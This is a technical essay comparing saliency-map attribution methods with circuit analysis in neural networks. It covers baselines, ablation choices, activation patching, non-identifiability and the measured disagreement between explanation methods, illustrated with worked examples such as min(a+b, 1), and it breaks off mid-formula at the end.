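# Non-identifiable circuits and disagreeing saliency maps: whether causal interventions make explanations less arbitrary

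## What do a saliency map and a circuit each claim to explain?

Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network produces the outputs it does. Anyone who has a network's parameters can compute every number inside it, but there can be billions of these numbers and they have no labels, so an explanation has to pick out the few things that matter. A saliency map, or feature attribution, gives each input feature, such as a pixel or word, a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. A circuit is the set of internal parts and connections said to produce a given behaviour. With either kind of explanation, researchers can often produce several different accounts of the same thing, with no obvious reason to prefer one.

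An image classifier or a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible answer. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself. Researchers therefore often use a logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. In the formulas below, f(x) is the logit of one chosen answer for an input x, and xᵢ is the input's i-th feature.

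### Scores for inputs

Saliency methods fall into two families. Gradient-based methods use the derivatives of f, which one backward pass computes for all features at once. Perturbation-based methods change the input, run the network again and record how f changes, so they don't need access to the network's internals. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the main methods in one notation, where x′ is a baseline input that represents the absence of the features.

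| Method | Score for feature i |
|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f/∂xᵢ at x, with or without its sign |
| Gradient × input | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x |
| SmoothGrad | average of ∂f/∂xᵢ over copies of x with added random noise |
| Occlusion | f(x) minus f(x with feature i, or a patch around it, set to a reference value) |
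| LIME | coefficient of feature i in a simple linear model of f, fitted to masked copies of x |
| KernelSHAP | coefficient from a similar regression, with weights that make it a Shapley value |

The plain gradient measures sensitivity to very small changes, so a feature that moved the prediction a long way can still score near zero if f has levelled off at x. Integrated gradients largely avoids this problem by accumulating the gradient from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, and its scores sum exactly to f(x) − f(x′). However, the scores depend on which baseline the user chooses. If it is an all-black image, a pixel that is black in the photograph has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and scores zero, even if the network relies on its being dark. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle in raw gradient maps of images, but the user must choose how much noise to add.

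Occlusion, the simplest perturbation method, covers part of an image with a grey square and scores that part by the drop in f. It fails when features are redundant. If either of two words is enough for the prediction, deleting only one changes nothing, so both score zero. The Shapley value, from game theory, handles such cases by adding features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in f when feature i is added. With d features that takes 2ᵈ evaluations, so KernelSHAP estimates the result by regression on a sample of masked inputs. LIME weights its masked copies of the input by their closeness to the original and usually keeps only a few features, and its scores are generally not Shapley values.

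A saliency map's claim is limited to one prediction and is relative to a baseline or a way of masking. The map can highlight the influential regions of an image without revealing how the network represents those pixels and uses them across its layers (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

### Parts, connections and ablation

Most circuit research studies transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each, called the residual stream. Attention heads and MLP blocks read from this stream and add their output back to it. Attention heads move information between token positions, while MLP blocks transform the information at each position separately. Researchers can therefore draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever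 a later component reads what an earlier one wrote. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, together with the claim that the subgraph produces a given behaviour.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known example of a circuit in a language model. It studies how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right completion is "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, the correct name's logit exceeded the other's by 3.56 on average, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. The paper traces this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this signal to turn attention away from "John", and a third group, called name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. A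 saliency map of the same prompt might give the second "John" a high score, but it would not show what the model does with that word.

Researchers test a claim like this by ablating components, which means replacing a component's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) with an uninformative value. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of reference inputs, and resampling ablation uses its value on some other input. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual level of an activation. They used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences with three unrelated names in place of the original two. This average removes information that varies among the reference sentences, such as which name appears, and keeps information that is constant, such as the fact that a name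 appears in that position.

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when the rest of the network is ablated. Wang and colleagues report that the IOI circuit achieves 87% of the full model's performance, because its mean logit difference was 0.46, or 13%, away from the full model's. That figure depends on what they ablated and how they scored the effect. They ablated only attention heads, leaving every MLP block running, and used logit difference as their metric. They could also have used accuracy or KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole probability distribution has moved.

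### Patching, in two directions

Ablation by zeros or means removes much of what a component carries at once. Activation patching is more selective, because it works on a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt might be the sentence above, and the corrupted one the same sentence with Mary doing the giving, so that the right completion becomes "John". The procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe is short:

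1. Run the network on one prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the other prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one and let the rest of the computation proceed.
3. Measure how far the output has moved, and repeat for every component of interest.

Activations can be copied in either direction between the clean and corrupted runs. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the right answer disappears, the activation it replaced was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run, and if the right answer comes back, that activation was sufficient to restore it.

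Noising and denoising can find different components. In a toy case from Heimersheim and Nanda, component C gives the right output only when A and B both do (an AND gate). Damaging either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Repairing either one leaves the other corrupted, so denoising finds neither. If C needs only one of the two (an OR gate), denoising finds both and noising finds neither. Something like the OR gate occurs in real networks. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name did so instead.

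Whether a component counts as "necessary" or "sufficient" depends on the pair of prompts. Patching traces only the difference between the two prompts, so the pair above cannot reveal a head that merely detects that a name should come next, since that is true of both. A component that passes the denoising test has not produced the behaviour alone, because its saved activation comes from a complete clean run and already contains the results of the earlier components that fed it. The faithfulness test is stricter, since the circuit has to produce the behaviour while the experimenter ablates everything else. But it is still a test of sufficiency, so it does not rule out other circuits that would also pass.

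### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Patching every connection in a large network takes at least one run per connection. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score a connection with activation e by

(e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e,

where L is the metric and the derivative comes from the clean run. This is a straight-line approximation to the effect of noising e, and two forward passes and one backward pass yield it for all connections at once.

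The approximation can be poor. On a small model that completes docstrings, the short descriptions inside Python code, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates only weakly matched the real patching effects (R² = 0.27). Ranking connections by their estimates still recovered circuits that earlier researchers had identified well, and on two of three tasks it beat ACDC, an automated search that removes a connection when patching it makes little difference. This gives the method only modest support, because Syed and colleagues call human-found circuits imperfect, and recovering them doesn't show that the estimates predict what an intervention will do.

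Apart from its sign, the formula is a gradient multiplied by a distance from a baseline, with the corrupted activation as the baseline. Like the plain gradient, it gives too small an estimate where the metric is locally flat at the clean input, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains. A variant called EAP-IG addresses this in the same way as integrated gradients. With KL divergence as the metric, the estimate is always zero, because the unaltered network's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, and so every gradient at that point is zero. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) extend the parallel across the field. They group occlusion with the patching methods and the plain gradient with attribution patching, and argue that the two literatures differ mainly in whether they score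 input features or internal components.

### Disagreement, non-identifiability and instability

Shared techniques make it likely that the two kinds of explanation also share their troubles, and these are easy to confuse.

Two methods disagree when they give different explanations of the same prediction or behaviour. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, which outputs 1 at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature a score of ½. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. A change of baseline counts here as a change of method, and both results are correct because each explains the change in output from a different baseline. On real networks, methods often disagree about how to rank features.

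Non-identifiability is a property of a single test rather than of a pair of methods. Several incompatible explanations pass the test, so passing it doesn't show which is right. Wang and colleagues imagine a network with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the right output. The behaviour survives when a researcher ablates everything except one of them, so each circuit is faithful, and finding one gives no hint of the other. To catch such cases, they added a stricter criterion called completeness, which requires the circuit and the full network to behave alike when the experimenter knocks the same components out of both. Their own IOI circuit met this criterion under random knockouts, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the full network differ by up to 87% of the original logit difference.

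A method is unstable, by contrast, if it gives different explanations when it is rerun or given another sample of data. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC three times for each setting of a simple copying task and got circuits whose connections differed from run to run. LIME and KernelSHAP can also be unstable, since in practice they use a random sample of masks.

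A larger sample can reduce instability caused by sampling noise, but it does not resolve non-identifiability, because the rival explanations would all still pass the test. The two problems can also occur together. When many circuits pass, sampling noise may determine which one a search returns, and Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret their own results this way.

The main argument for circuits is that they have to pass a strict test. A circuit must keep a behaviour going when the rest of the network is disabled, and a great many subgraphs would fail, whereas there is no agreed standard that a saliency map must meet. But before running this test, the experimenter chooses a replacement value, a set of prompts and a metric, and each choice can affect the result much as a baseline affects a saliency map. Does a causal test of the network's internals therefore leave fewer acceptable explanations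 than a saliency method does?

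## How can a fully known function have several explanations?

Part of the trouble with explanations might simply be that networks are large and nobody can inspect everything in them. If that were the whole trouble, rival explanations would disappear for a function small enough to write on one line. They don't. Take

f(a, b) = min(a + b, 1),

where a and b can be anything from 0 to 1. The output rises with the sum of a and b until the sum reaches 1, and it stays at 1 from then on. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network that behaves in this way to show how levelling off misleads saliency methods. Here a and b serve first as input features and then as the outputs of two components inside a network. The example is deliberately ambiguous. It illustrates a possibility and is not evidence about real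 networks.

### As two input features

At a = b = 1 the sum is 2, well past the point where f levels off. A small change to either input leaves the output at 1, so both derivatives are zero and the gradient gives scores of (0, 0). Gradient × input gives the same result, since 1 × 0 is still 0. Occlusion with a reference value of zero does no better when it removes one input at a time:

- without a: f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0
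- without b: f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 1 − 1 = 0
- without both: f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1 − 0 = 1

Each input scores zero, yet removing both takes away the entire output.

Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) follows the points (α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The output along this line is min(2α, 1), so the derivative with respect to a is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the change in a, 1 − 0, gives a score of ½. By symmetry, b also scores ½. Shapley values give the same scores. Whichever input changes from 0 to 1 first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing, so each input's average contribution over the two orders is ½.

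If the baseline is (½, ½) instead, the output there is already min(½ + ½, 1) = 1. The sum of the inputs never falls below 1 on the way to (1, 1), so the derivative used by integrated gradients is zero all along the line. In both Shapley orders, the output stays at 1 at every step. Both methods therefore give (0, 0), and these scores correctly sum to f(1, 1) − f(½, ½) = 0.

Either baseline can be defended. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, recommends a baseline whose output is near zero. This favours (0, 0). But if each input is 0 or 1 equally often, (½, ½) is the average input. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the average as arguably a reasonable baseline, though only for linear models, and f is not linear. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask what they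 want to measure differences against, which is sensible but makes the answer depend on the user's purpose.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a variant that avoids picking a single baseline by drawing baselines from a distribution and averaging the resulting Shapley values. Suppose the two inputs always match, and the baseline is (0, 0) half the time and (1, 1) the other half. Each input scores ½ with the first baseline and 0 with the second, for an average of ¼. Averaging the baselines before computing the scores would give 0 instead. Someone still has to choose the distribution and which of these two procedures to use.

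The methods can disagree even when they share a baseline. From (0, ½), the straight line reaches a sum of 1 after a third of its length, so integrated gradients scores a at 1 × ⅓ = ⅓ and b at ½ × ⅓ = ⅙. Shapley values are ¼ each, because whichever input comes first adds ½ and the other adds nothing. Both pairs add up to ½, the correct total. Once the baseline is fixed, only Shapley values satisfy one particular list of axioms, but integrated gradients satisfies a different list. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar disagreement for min(x₁, x₂) and thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

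Sundararajan and colleagues require that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this requirement at x = 2 on their example, the one-variable function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This is the function f with x in place of a + b. When a and b are separate inputs, however, changing only one of them (within the range from 0 to 1) does not change the output, so the requirement no longer makes the scores (0, 0) a mistake.

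### As two components

Suppose instead that a and b are the outputs of components A and B in a small network. The network receives a bit x, which is 0 or 1 equally often. Both components copy x, and the network outputs min(a + b, 1), so its output always equals x. A researcher can keep both components, either one, or neither, which gives four possible circuits. The table shows what each circuit outputs when the researcher replaces the missing components' outputs with zero or with their mean, ½.

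| Components kept | Zero ablation, x = 0 | Zero ablation, x = 1 | Mean ablation, x = 0 | Mean ablation, x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | min(0 + 0, 1) = 0 | min(1 + 1, 1) = 1 | min(0 + 0, 1) = 0 | min(1 + 1, 1) = 1 |
| {A} | min(0 + 0, 1) = 0 | min(1 + 0, 1) = 1 | min(0 + ½, 1) = ½ | min(1 + ½, 1) = 1 |
| {B} | min(0 + 0, 1) = 0 | min(0 + 1, 1) = 1 | min(½ + 0, 1) = ½ | min(½ + 1, 1) = 1 |
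| none | min(0 + 0, 1) = 0 | min(0 + 0, 1) = 0 | min(½ + ½, 1) = 1 | min(½ + ½, 1) = 1 |

Under zero ablation, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the network exactly. Under mean ablation, only {A, B} does, because {A} and {B} each output ½ when they should output 0. If the researcher reads any output above 0.75 as 1 and anything else as 0, {A} and {B} pass again. If the researcher tests only x = 1 under mean ablation, every circuit passes, including the empty circuit.

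Whether {A} passes depends entirely on the value that replaces B's output. If that value is c, the circuit {A} outputs c when x = 0 and 1 when x = 1, so its only error is c, at x = 0. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a model and has no reason to be neutral. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that a mean can be a value that never occurs in practice. Mueller's objection applies more directly to this network, because A and B never output their mean of ½. They do output zero half the time, but zero isn't neutral here either, because it signals that x = 0. Optimal ablation, which uses whatever constant least harms the model's performance, would set c to zero, and {A} would pass. Resampling B's output from the other value of x would set c to 1 when x = 0. The circuit would then output 1 instead of 0, and a threshold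 of 0.75 would no longer correct the error.

The cut-off at 0.75 is an all-or-nothing metric. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using such metrics to search for components, because changes that don't cross the threshold don't show up. They object less to using accuracy to confirm a finished circuit, since getting the answer right is often what matters, and they expect metrics to agree at that stage. In this example the metrics disagree, even though the test is confirmatory.

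The success of the empty circuit looks like a trick, and there is a standard safeguard against it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) normalises its scores by the result of ablating everything. Faithfulness becomes

(circuit − empty circuit) / (full network − empty circuit).

With mean ablation and x = 1 alone, this is (1 − 1)/(1 − 1), or 0/0, because there is no difference to measure. The scores from the baseline (½, ½) were zero for the same reason.

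Another criterion can break the tie between {A} and {B}. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls a circuit complete if ablating it does about as much damage as ablating the whole network. This check is simpler than the completeness test Wang and colleagues applied to the IOI circuit. Under zero ablation at x = 1, removing A leaves B running and the output at 1, so {A} is not complete. Removing both A and B brings the output to 0, so {A, B} is complete.

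This does not work in general, at least while researchers also want small circuits. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse circuits as combinations of logic gates, such as the OR gate that f computes on bits. They show that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness includes every edge of each AND gate but only one edge of each OR gate, and any one will do. The smallest complete circuit includes every edge of each OR gate and any one edge of each AND gate. Switching from faithfulness to completeness therefore moves the arbitrary choice of edge from OR gates to AND gates. A researcher who requires both keeps all the edges, which makes the circuit larger.

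The search procedure may choose between the explanations without anyone noticing. Suppose a search starts with both components and drops any whose zero ablation leaves the output unchanged. If it tries A first, it drops A, then keeps B because dropping B as well would change the output at x = 1, so it returns {B}. If it tries B first, it returns {A}. Attribution patching returns neither component. The gradient is zero at x = 1 and the distance to the replacement value is zero at x = 0, so the estimated effect of each component is zero on both inputs. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for noising in general: searches that test one component at a time recover part of an OR gate, while gradient estimates recover none of it.

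### Where the choice enters

The outcome of every intervention is fixed. For example, f(0, 1) is 1, and {A} under mean ablation outputs ½ when x = 0. Explanations can differ because people choose how to summarize many such outcomes as two scores or one subgraph.

For the input features, if a and b can only be 0 or 1, the function is 0 when both are 0 and 1 in the other three cases. A saliency map with additive scores summarises it as a starting value plus a score for each input that is present. Starting from 0, scores of 1 and 1 are right when only one input is present but give 2 when both are. Scores of ½ and ½ are right when both are present but give ½ when only one is. No two scores fit all four cases, so an additive attribution, which Sundararajan and Najmi describe as "a kind of forced linearization of the function", must get at least one wrong.

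The expression a + b − ab fits all four outcomes because its last term accounts for how the inputs interact, but it is no more compact than a list of those outcomes. A complete set of such terms for n inputs has 2ⁿ members, one for every combination of inputs, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. An explanation short enough for people to use has to leave most of them out.

A circuit compresses differently, by counting each component as either in or out, whatever the size of its effect. Mueller observes that causal methods often measure effects on a continuous scale and then apply an arbitrary threshold to decide which components to keep. He compares the resulting problem to an old puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Removing just one rock makes no difference, just as with a and b. People can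 agree on what would have happened in every case and still disagree about which rock broke the bottle.

For zero ablation, {A} and {B} are compatible, and the right explanation is "either one is enough", which is hardly longer than naming one circuit. But an ordinary circuit is a list of components and edges, and it cannot express "either". Chen and colleagues try to supply the missing information by labelling the gates, which they tell apart by comparing a noising circuit with a denoising one, since the two procedures miss different gates. It is less clear how often real networks need these labels. Redundancy is common in them, but Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous, fully interchangeable causes in a large language model, where contributions more often add up.

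### Corresponding choices

Researchers have listed the choices involved in both saliency methods and circuit analysis. Sarpong and Commey name five for saliency methods, including the reference input and what it means for a feature to be absent. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) names six for the ablation step alone, among them the replacement value, the type of component and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. Several choices on one list have a clear counterpart on the other, though the lists do not match item for item.

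Choosing which output a feature attribution explains corresponds to choosing the metric for a circuit. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) shows that the Shapley values of a single logit or probit model can differ in sign, and in which feature ranks highest, depending on whether they explain the probability, the log odds or the final yes-or-no decision. The number of top features that a user keeps corresponds to the size of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda weigh size against performance, and consider 80% of performance from 1% of the components more impressive than 90% from 10%. That preference is reasonable, but it doesn't determine how large the circuit should be.

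An explanation also depends on the unit of analysis. A saliency method can score single pixels or superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels treated as one feature. A circuit can consist of whole components or the individual edges between them.

A saliency map for one input, or a circuit tested on one set of prompts, may not hold for others. In a program-code task from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the two prompts in each pair share a variable name, so patching between them misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. Early experiments with such patching easily produced good scores, but the circuits were unsatisfying.

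| Saliency map | Circuit | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ablation value | Integrated gradients gives ½ each from (0, 0) and zero from (½, ½). {A} is exact under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. |
| Explained output | Metric | From (0, ½), Shapley values are ¼ each for f and ½ each for "f is above 0.75". Under mean ablation, {A} fails on exact output and passes with the 0.75 cut-off. |
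| Top-k cut | Circuit size | With scores of ½ each, keeping one feature means picking a or b arbitrarily. Under zero ablation, keeping one component means picking A or B. |
| Pixels or superpixels | Nodes or edges | Occlusion gives a and b zero separately and 1 as a single feature. If A and B form a single node, the tie between {A} and {B} disappears. |
| Single input | Prompt set | The gradient is (0, 0) at (1, 1) but (1, 1) at (0.2, 0.2). Under mean ablation, the empty circuit passes on x = 1 and fails on x = 0. |

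## How far do saliency methods disagree about one prediction, and why?

Changing the baseline can turn two equal scores for a one-line function into two zeros. Such examples don't show how often methods conflict on ordinary models and data. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and measured it on four datasets.

They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at three American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees came from the companies' explainable machine learning groups and mailing lists, and all used methods such as LIME in their daily work, so the 84% is weak evidence about data scientists in general.

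Of the 25 interviewees, 24 thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of a prediction. They looked instead at the top features, their order and their signs. One of them had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

### Measuring disagreement

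Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest takes the k features with the largest scores, ignoring sign, from explanations E₁ and E₂:

feature agreement = |top-k(E₁) ∩ top-k(E₂)| / k

If two top-five lists share four features, their feature agreement is 0.8. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists, so the lists A, B, C, D, E and B, C, D, E, A have a feature agreement of 1 but a rank agreement of 0. Two other measures add the requirement that a shared feature have the same sign in both lists. The last two measures compare how two methods order a chosen set of features. One is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, and the other is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

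The study applied six methods to each prediction: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. That makes 15 pairs of methods. The table gives some of the results for neural networks.

| Data | Network | Features scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (risk scores of criminal defendants) | feed-forward network | 7 attributes, such as age and prior offences | 14 of the 15 pairs had negative rank correlations on several defendants |
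| AG News (topics of news sentences) | LSTM, a recurrent network | words | rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs, with k = 11 |
| Photographs | ResNet-18 | superpixels | rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP |
| Photographs | ResNet-18 | single pixels | rank correlation of 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad |

The conflicts mostly come from differences between the methods, and sampling noise is an unlikely cause. Krishna and colleagues raised the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much, or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. On COMPAS, they ran KernelSHAP on all 128 subsets of the seven features, which gives exact Shapley values.

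The agreement figures are easier to judge against chance. If two methods ranked d features at random, their top-k lists would share k/d of their features on average, and their rank agreement would average 1/d. On COMPAS, with k = 5 and d = 7, random rankings would average a feature agreement of 5/7, or about 0.71. Feature agreement could never fall below 0.6, because two sets of five features out of seven must share at least three. The study counts anything under 0.75 as non-trivial disagreement, but on COMPAS even a feature agreement above that threshold is weak evidence that the methods have identified the same important features.

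For random rankings, the expected rank agreement is the same at every k, but the methods' rank agreement on COMPAS fell as k grew. This suggests that the methods agree more about the top features than about the rest. Rank agreement was lower on German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants with 20 features. The agreement expected by chance is also lower there, at 1/20 compared with 1/7 on COMPAS, which fits the paper's suggestion that more features allow more possible orders to disagree about.

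On AG News, 11 words are about a quarter of an average sentence, so random rankings would have a feature agreement of about 0.25 and a rank agreement of about 0.02. Most pairs of methods did little better than chance at putting the same word in the same position. Krishna and colleagues describe a rank agreement under 0.1 as disagreement on over 90% of the top features, but this counts words that appear in both lists at different positions as disagreements. The plain gradient and gradient × input, for example, shared 61% of their top words.

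The image comparison between superpixels and pixels changes the methods as well as the features, so it doesn't isolate the effect of finer features, which the study suggests may matter a good deal. LIME and KernelSHAP, the methods used on superpixels, are closely related, since both fit a linear model to masked copies of the input. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which were used on pixels, also disagreed consistently on tabular data, where there were few features. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run the same pair of methods on both pixels and superpixels.

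### Whether the measure exaggerates

Some of the disagreement may come from comparing ranks instead of scores. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) gives the example of a film review, "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two methods score "great" far above every other word, at 1.00 and 0.80. The other six words get scores from 0.01 to 0.06, but in opposite orders. Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, compares the order of every pair of words. The methods agree on the 6 pairs that include "great" and disagree on the other 15, so τ is (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43. Pearson's r, which compares the scores themselves, is 0.99, which better matches how similar the two maps would look to a reader.

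Neely and colleagues had reported in 2021 that saliency methods have weak rank correlations on text classifiers. Jukić and colleagues used the same two models on four datasets and computed both coefficients. Their methods included DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, the results were:

| Model | Kendall's τ, range over four datasets | Pearson's r, range over four datasets |
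|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 0.15 to 0.43 | 0.33 to 0.64 |
| DistilBERT, a small transformer | 0.10 to 0.13 | 0.20 to 0.27 |

Pearson's r is higher than Kendall's τ throughout, and Jukić and colleagues conclude that r estimates agreement better. But part of the gap arises because the two measures have different scales. For normally distributed scores, an r of 0.64 corresponds to a τ of about 0.44, almost exactly what they found on the dataset with the highest agreement. On DistilBERT, agreement is low by either measure, so the rank problem in the film review cannot explain most of the disagreement.

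Agreement also depends on the architecture. DeepLIFT and its Shapley variant, Deep-SHAP, agreed perfectly on the LSTM, but their τ on DistilBERT was between 0.16 and 0.28. Proofs that two methods are equivalent usually assume a certain kind of network. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that the main version of DeepLIFT approaches integrated gradients for small changes in input, in networks built only from linear layers and monotonic nonlinear functions. They warn that this equivalence does not automatically extend to transformers.

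Jukić and colleagues were surprised to find that saliency methods agreed less on examples the model had learned easily than on ambiguous ones.

### How people choose between explanations

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 people to compare pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions. About half were academics, and about half had taken part in the interviews. In 68% of responses, participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked pairs with high disagreement, so this figure shows that people notice the conflicts the measures detect, but not how common those conflicts are.

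When participants saw a disagreement, they said they would rely on KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was offered, compared with 7.0% for gradient × input. A third of their stated reasons cited the method's theory or publication date, not the explanation on the screen.

The study also asked how people settled such conflicts in their own work. Of the 14 who answered, seven named a rule of thumb, such as ease of use, recency or good documentation. Five gave no way of deciding, and two proposed measuring how well each explanation fits the model. The paper's headline figure of 86% combines the first two groups. The sample is too small to estimate how practitioners in general behave, but the answers show that experienced users can lack a principled way to choose.

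### One true ranking or several quantities?

Choosing a method by its reputation is a bad idea if one explanation is right and the other wrong. Jukić and colleagues believe this is the case. They argue that a single trained model can have only one ranking of features for a given decision, so when two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. Krishna and colleagues lean the same way, suggesting that methods may produce "differently false explanations" of complex models. If this is right, agreement between methods is some evidence that they are correct, and researchers have used it that way.

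Two saliency methods can rank features differently without either being wrong, because "importance" has more than one meaning. This can happen even with a simple linear function we know completely. Let f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂, and consider the input (1, 10), where the output is 13. The gradient is (3, 1), which ranks x₁ first. Gradient × input gives (3, 10), which ranks x₂ first. A small change to x₁ moves the output more than an equal change to x₂, but x₂ contributes 10 of the 13.

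The gradient's ranking also depends on the units of the inputs. If x₂ is a length in millimetres and someone records it in centimetres instead, the same input becomes (1, 1) and the function becomes 3x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is now (3, 10), so the ranking has reversed, although every prediction is the same. Gradient × input gives (3, 10) in either unit.

The same distinction explains a regular pattern on COMPAS. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but methods from different groups consistently disagreed. On a linear function, SmoothGrad equals the gradient, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline equals gradient × input. Each pair also ranks features identically in logistic regression, because the logistic curve multiplies every derivative by a common factor. The pattern held across the models the study tested,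 including logistic regression, so neural networks' complexity cannot be its only cause.

Sarpong and Commey therefore argue that the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed. In their view, two methods tell a user something about the model by disagreeing only if they share four things:

- the value function, which defines what the model outputs when some features are absent
- the baseline
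- the path from the baseline to the input
- the distribution of perturbations, which decides which altered inputs count as nearby

A user with two conflicting maps can check whether the methods match on each of these. If they all match but the scores still differ, the likely reason is sampling error or a fault in one of the methods. If any differ, the user has to decide which version fits the question they want to answer.

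This reply is persuasive for the conflicts above, but slightly overstated. Sarpong and Commey write that disagreement under different choices reflects the choices and not the model. Yet Shapley values and integrated gradients with the same baseline always agree on a function that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. When they differ, as they did for min(a + b, 1) from the baseline (0, ½), the difference comes from the choice of path, but it also shows that the features interact.

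"It computes a different quantity" could also be used to excuse any method. Some methods produce much the same map after a researcher randomises the network's weights, and such a map can hardly be measuring anything the network has learned. The argument of Jukić and colleagues also applies again once the user has specified the quantity, because there is then one right answer, and two methods that claim to estimate it cannot both be right if they differ.

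### Straight lines fitted to different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods, including all six in the disagreement study, approximate the model near one input with a simpler function. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they approximate over and in the loss function they use to measure the approximation's error.

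The earlier example min(a + b, 1) shows how this causes conflict. Let s be the sum a + b, which is 2 at the input (1, 1). For values of s between 1 and 2 the output is always 1, so a flat line fits perfectly and the sum appears not to matter. Over the whole range from 0 to 2, the straight line with the smallest average squared error is ¼ + s/2, so the sum appears to matter a good deal. Each line fits its own range better than the other does. The flat line predicts 1 at s = 0, where the true output is 0, and the sloped line predicts 1¼ at s = 2, where the true output is 1.

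Han and colleagues prove a general "no free lunch" theorem that no explanation method can be the best in every neighbourhood. The conflict in this example arises because the function bends. If a model were linear over all the inputs, one set of slopes would fit every neighbourhood.

Methods can still report different things about the same line. Some give the slope with respect to the feature's value, while others give the slope with respect to a switch that takes the feature from its baseline to its actual value. This is why x₂ scored 1 under some methods and 10 under others in the linear example.

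Han and colleagues advise users to pick the method that is most faithful to the model, and Krishna and colleagues add that the user should first define what the explanation is for. This is better than going by a method's reputation, but it needs a neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey describe a test called infidelity that makes the dependence explicit. Let I be a random perturbation that someone subtracts from the input x, and let φ be the list of scores. Infidelity is the average of

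(I · φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

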